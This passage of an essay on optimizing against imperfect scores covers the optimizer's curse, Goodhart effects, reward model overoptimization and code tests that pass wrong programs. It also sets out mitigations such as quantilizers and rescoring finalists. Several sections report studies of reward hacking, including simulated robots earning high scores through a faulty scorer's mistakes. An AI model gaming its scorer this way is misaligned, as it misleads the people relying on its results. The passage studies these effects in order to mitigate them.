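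AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar distinction. It accepts that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that these tasks are only a narrow part of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in AI's abilities, to limit how fast AI transforms society. The difficulty of scoring is part of the reason, since a company can learn whether a new way of working is better only by trying it for a while.

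Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that verifiability is a matter of degree. He argues that the usual training techniques still work when scores are slow to arrive, but take longer, and that skills models learn on easily checked tasks carry over to others. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-check tasks. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a score that takes more work to obtain multiplies the total work without making the search impossible. But the multiplier in the example above was 5,000, and it would be far larger for a hospital trial. His forecast therefore depends mainly on how well skills carry over, because a model that proposes better ideas needs fewer trials.

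### Does hardness limit what AI can do?

Some critics of the idea that AI could become very powerful have argued from complexity theory. They argue that many useful problems take exponentially more computing as they grow, so a far more intelligent machine would soon reach the same limits as people. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this argument needs many doubtful premises and doesn't account for the possibility of using more resources, the constant factors that complexity theory leaves out, or the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

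The point about more resources is the least convincing of these for problems that require 2^n steps, because a computer a million times faster handles only about twenty more decisions in the same time. Better methods can help much more. At n = 60, a method that takes 2^n steps needs 1.15 quintillion, while one that takes 1.3^n steps, which is still exponential, needs about 7 million.

A small advantage can bring large returns even when the best option is hard to find, because a competitor only has to be better than its rivals. If one firm has a 55% chance of beating another in each of 1,001 independent contests, it will win the majority of them more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, a firm whose AI system plans delivery rounds that are 2% shorter than a rival's can take the rival's customers without ever finding the shortest rounds. NP-hardness limits both firms, so it does little to protect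 the weaker one.

Knowing a problem's complexity is a decent guide to its difficulty, especially if we ask about typical cases and approximate answers, as a commenter points out in LessWrong's discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI*. *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI, on the grounds that its results mainly describe fully general methods as problems grow without bound. The commenter adds that if complexity ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it either. Human intelligence shows that a fast enough program for human-like thinking exists, but not that anyone can find it quickly.

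Iris van Rooij and colleagues took up that second question in 2024. They imagined an engineer who wants to use machine learning to produce a human-like AI. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Her program must be of limited length, but it only has to do noticeably better than chance at behaving as people would. They argued that if an algorithm could always find such a program in polynomial time, every NP problem would have a fast randomized algorithm. Few theorists believe that, so van Rooij and colleagues concluded that learning from data can't in practice produce human-like intelligence.

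Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof assumes a learner that must handle a very wide range of patterns of behaviour, including some that a theorist has designed to encode hard problems. The engineer has to learn only from the behaviour of actual people, which may have structure that makes it much easier to learn. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and would have to account for which patterns a particular learning system can easily learn.

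His objection succeeds against the proof as a claim about AI. The same objection applies to an economist's proof that choosing is hard on menus no shopper ever meets. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and van Rooij and colleagues could fairly ask what structure would make it easy. But anyone who claims impossibility has the burden of proof, and they can't meet it with a theorem about all possible patterns.

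Hardness is a more serious obstacle when someone has deliberately made the problem hard, as the designer of an encryption system does. Nobody chooses a delivery firm's addresses or a programmer's next task to be hard, and in these cases the practical limit is more often the quality of the model's proposals or the resources needed to score them.

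## Limiting the damage when the score is imperfect

Scoring an option often takes little work only because the scorer measures something simpler than what the decision-maker wants. The council's traffic model predicts journey times, sometimes wrongly, and leaves out noise and accidents. A reward model predicts which answer people would prefer, but it has learned from a limited number of examples. The error is the difference between an option's score and its true value. In a large menu, the option with the highest score tends to be good, but it also tends to be one that the scorer overrates.

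### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the council compares three equally good plans, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of 1 point. Each plan's score is therefore right on average. But the council picks the plan with the highest score, and the highest of three such errors averages 0.85 points, so the chosen plan will turn out, on average, 0.85 points worse than its score.

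Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It shrinks when the plans' true values differ more, because the best plan then often wins without a lucky error. In their correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the average disappointment as 0.54 when the three true values are one point apart and 0.07 when they are three points apart.

Choosing from more plans makes the disappointment worse. Suppose the council scores 1,000 plans, and the true values and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a spread of 1. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so the scores have a spread of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24 spreads above the mean, so the top score averages about 4.6. Because true values and errors vary equally, each contributes half of the top score on average,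 and the top-scoring plan is worth only about 2.3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If both averages are zero, the expected true value of an option with score s is

s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the spread. If the errors had a spread of 2, the top score would average 7.2 and its plan would be worth only 1.4.

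The council still does much better than if it picked a plan at random, which would average zero. With a million plans, the top score would average 6.9 and the plan would be worth 3.4 on average. In this case, the curse is a reason to distrust the chosen plan's score, but not to search less.

### When large errors are not rare enough

Searching more options can do harm if the errors in the score are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. A normal error exceeds 4 standard deviations about once in 32,000 options, and 8 standard deviations about once in 1.6 quadrillion, so a very high score usually combines a good option with a moderate error. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from one huge error, regardless of how good the option is.

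A simple bug can have the same effect. Suppose the model scores most plans exactly but adds several hundred points to one plan in 10,000, a different amount each time.

| Plans scored | Chance that at least one has the bug | Average true value of the top plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 0 |

If the council could find the top-scoring plan among all 2^60, it would almost certainly get one with the bug. It would do better with a method that could examine only 1,000 plans. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result about AI systems that pursue a fixed objective in a complex environment. Under their conditions, a system that acts randomly is safe, one that pursues the objective very capably tends to cause a catastrophe, and one whose capabilities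 are limited by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a decision-maker who demands ever higher scores. They prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the options that qualify falls back to the average of the whole menu. If the error has a light enough tail and true values have no upper limit, the qualifying options' average true value grows without limit instead. The scores of the two reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

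That finding offers limited reassurance, because errors probably aren't independent of true values. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, point out that ambitious plans may both matter more and be harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post objects that a score can be accurate for ordinary options and meaningless for others. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with more smiling dolls than people.

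### When a checker only passes or fails

Some scorers only accept or reject. Suppose one in 1,000 of the programs that a model writes is correct, and a firm's trial runs pass every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 programs, the trial runs would pass all 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the 1,099 accepted programs would be correct.

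Drawing more programs doesn't raise this share, because each accepted program has the same 9% chance of being correct. With 3,000 attempts, the firm has a 95% chance of getting at least one correct program, but about 30 wrong ones will also pass. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes such a correct program as one the model "can produce but not pick".

A second test can help a great deal. If it also passes 1% of wrong programs, it leaves about ten of the 999 wrong programs that passed the first test, and 91% of the programs that pass both are correct. This works only if the tests miss different mistakes. A better model helps about as much. If one in ten of its programs were correct, 92% of those that passed the first test would be correct.

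Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on short programming tasks. They ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed the standard ones. One task was to pick out the positive numbers from a list. A wrong program turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the standard tests because they contained no decimals.

Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some of them, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a stronger model's first attempts, so no number of attempts would have made them as accurate as the stronger model. False passes also became more common with more attempts per task, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the programs accepted later were mostly for hard tasks, where a pass was more likely to be false. When a wrong program did four times as much harm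 as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested.

### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Gao and colleagues (2022) measured the same problem with reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its preferences. A smaller model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 60,000, and the large model scored that choice. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Independent, normally distributed errors would only have slowed the rise, so the errors can't all have been of that kind.

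They found that the gain from choosing the best of n answers follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, and α and β depend on the smaller model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero when d is twice as large. For example, a gain that peaks at 60 answers would return to zero at about 690,000 answers if the formula still held for that many.

More recent experiments show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers from a small language model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

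In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how simulated robots can get high scores through the scorer's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. The robot's controller proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a second simulation with deliberate errors chose among them. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulation raised it to 49.8%, so the faulty one gave about half the benefit of the accurate one. But on one task, handing over a soda, success fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers chose that example because the effect was strong, and each percentage is based on ten attempts.

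Collecting more human judgements improves the reward model, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that in a simplified model the greatest possible gain grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used for training. Doubling the gain would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion. This formula fits the paper's experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, although a plain logarithm fits almost as well.

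### Drawing fewer candidates

The simplest remedy is to stop generating answers before the scorer's errors are likely to decide which one is chosen. If a scorer is misleading only about the 5% of answers it rates highest, a sample of ten answers has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of fifty has a 92% chance.

To decide how many answers to sample, a developer can score one batch with both the usual scorer and a more accurate one. The highest score among n answers lies at percentile u with density n × u^(n−1), where u runs from 0 to 1, so this one batch can be used to estimate the average true value of the top-scoring answer for every n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose this calibration in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and prove that, under certain conditions, the average true value has at most one turning point as n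 grows. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because the theorem also allows the true value to keep rising.

Stopping early means missing rare good answers. An answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 2% chance of appearing in 20. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that early stopping does not improve accuracy where accuracy keeps rising with more samples. The right limit on the number of candidates also depends on the scorer. Aouad and colleagues' analysis implies that this number can safely grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the scorer.

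### Discounting uncertain scores

Smith and Winkler propose replacing each score with the expected true value given that score. If all scores are equally reliable, this halves every score in the council's example. The council is no longer disappointed, but it still picks the same plan.

The choice can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one plan scores 5 with an error spread of 2, and another scores 3 with an error spread of 0.5. By the formula above, the first is worth 5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 1 on average and the second is worth 3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4, so the council should take the second. The council has to know how much true values and errors vary to make this correction. It could estimate part of the error by running the model on traffic counts from different weeks, but this wouldn't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time.

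Yu and colleagues estimate reliability from how unusual an answer is. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction for an answer is poor, it probably differs from those the reward model can judge well, so they subtract a penalty from the answer's score. With 512 answers, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the school problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder tasks.

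The penalty takes about as much computation as the original score, and it can reject an excellent answer because it is unusual. Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method by Huang and colleagues for the same reason, since it keeps the system's choices close to the model's usual answers. On the harder tasks, picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model was 22.1% accurate, twice as accurate as combining the two, so the developer needed a different scorer for those tasks more than a better penalty.

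### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* picks at random from a top fraction of options, such as the best-scoring 10% of the actions that people would ordinarily take, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives her guarantee that the expected harm of a pick from the top 10% is at most ten times that of an ordinary action. For the top 1%, it is at most a hundred times.

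Suppose a firm's managers sometimes cause harm that the score leaves out, costing an average of £100 per decision. Picking at random from the top 10% of their usual actions by score makes each of those actions ten times as likely, so the average harm is at most £1,000, even if every harmful action is in that group. Taking the highest-scoring of ten ordinary actions has the same limit, because an action is at most ten times as likely to appear in ten draws as in one.

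A quantilizer also works well for the council whose model has a bug. If the council picks at random from the top 1% of plans, about one pick in a hundred has the bug, and the average true value is about 2.6 however large the menu is. The council only has to estimate where the top 1% begins, not find the top-scoring plan. But the fraction mustn't be too small, because almost all the plans in the top 0.01% have the bug.

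The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary actions are. If managers often cause serious harm, ten times as much may be unacceptable. The limit also weakens over repeated decisions, since ten picks from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

*Soft best-of-N* is a less strict version of the same idea. It picks one of N candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments with 75 candidates, it raised the safe completion rate from 47.8% to 52.2% when the faulty simulation made the robot arm respond too strongly, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% when the simulation had objects in the wrong places. No single setting worked best for every kind of error.

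### Scoring the finalists again

A decision-maker with a more accurate but expensive scorer can use it only on the candidates that a cheaper scorer ranks highest. Suppose the council's engineers can determine a plan's true value exactly for £5,000. If the traffic model is used to pick the top 20 of 1,000 plans and the engineers choose the best of those, the chosen plan has an average true value of about 3.1, compared with 2.3 using the traffic model alone. Sending all 1,000 plans to the engineers would raise the average only to 3.24, and would cost £5 million instead of £100,000.

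The second scorer has to catch mistakes that the first one misses. Khattar and colleagues tried removing every movement that the faulty simulation predicted to be unsafe, then choosing the highest-scoring one left. This rule chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when there were five candidates and in 161 when there were 75. The simulation had predicted that all of these movements were safe, so no rule based on its predictions could have removed them. Two AI judges with similar training may likewise miss the same mistakes.

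The finalists are also difficult to judge, because they are the plans the traffic model is most likely to have overrated. If some of them look good for reasons that would fool an engineer too, the engineers will be less reliable on the finalists than their record on ordinary plans suggests.

### How to notice the problem

The warning sign is a score that keeps rising while an independent check levels off or falls. When the robot had to place a frying pan, increasing the number of candidate movements from five to 75 raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, but the accurate simulation's score for the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

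A growing gap between the score and the check doesn't by itself show that comparing more plans does harm. With normally distributed errors, the top of ten plans scores 2.2 and is worth 1.1, while the top of 1,000 scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The gap roughly doubles, but so does the benefit to the council.

Checking can take a lot of work. To reliably detect a fall in success from 80% to 75%, a firm would need to check about 1,100 decisions at each of the two settings, and a rare disaster might still not appear in the sample. The firm also has to avoid choosing or training its system to pass the check, because the check would then become part of the score and the firm would need a new check.

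### Checkers that accept nothing wrong

Extra attempts are much safer when the checker is *sound*, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer. If the firm's test passed none of the wrong programs, the share of accepted programs that were correct would rise from 9% to 100%, and drawing more programs could only help. Stroebl and colleagues count proof checkers as sound. A checker that rejects some correct proofs does less harm than one that accepts wrong ones, because the model can write another proof.

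A sound proof checker still can't detect when a formal statement differs from the conjecture it was meant to express. Suppose a model tries to prove formal versions of 1,000 conjectures. Ten contain mistakes that make them easy to prove, and the model proves all ten, along with five of the others. Ten of its fifteen proofs are then valid proofs of the wrong statement. The search selects for faulty statements, just as a search over plans selects for overrated ones.

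This problem is much easier to manage because an expert can examine a short statement without reading the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the statement this way when they certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described in the previous section.

The difficulty is greater when the statement has to describe the world. A proof can show that a haulage firm's delivery route is the fastest for a given list of travel times, but someone still has to check whether the travel times are right.
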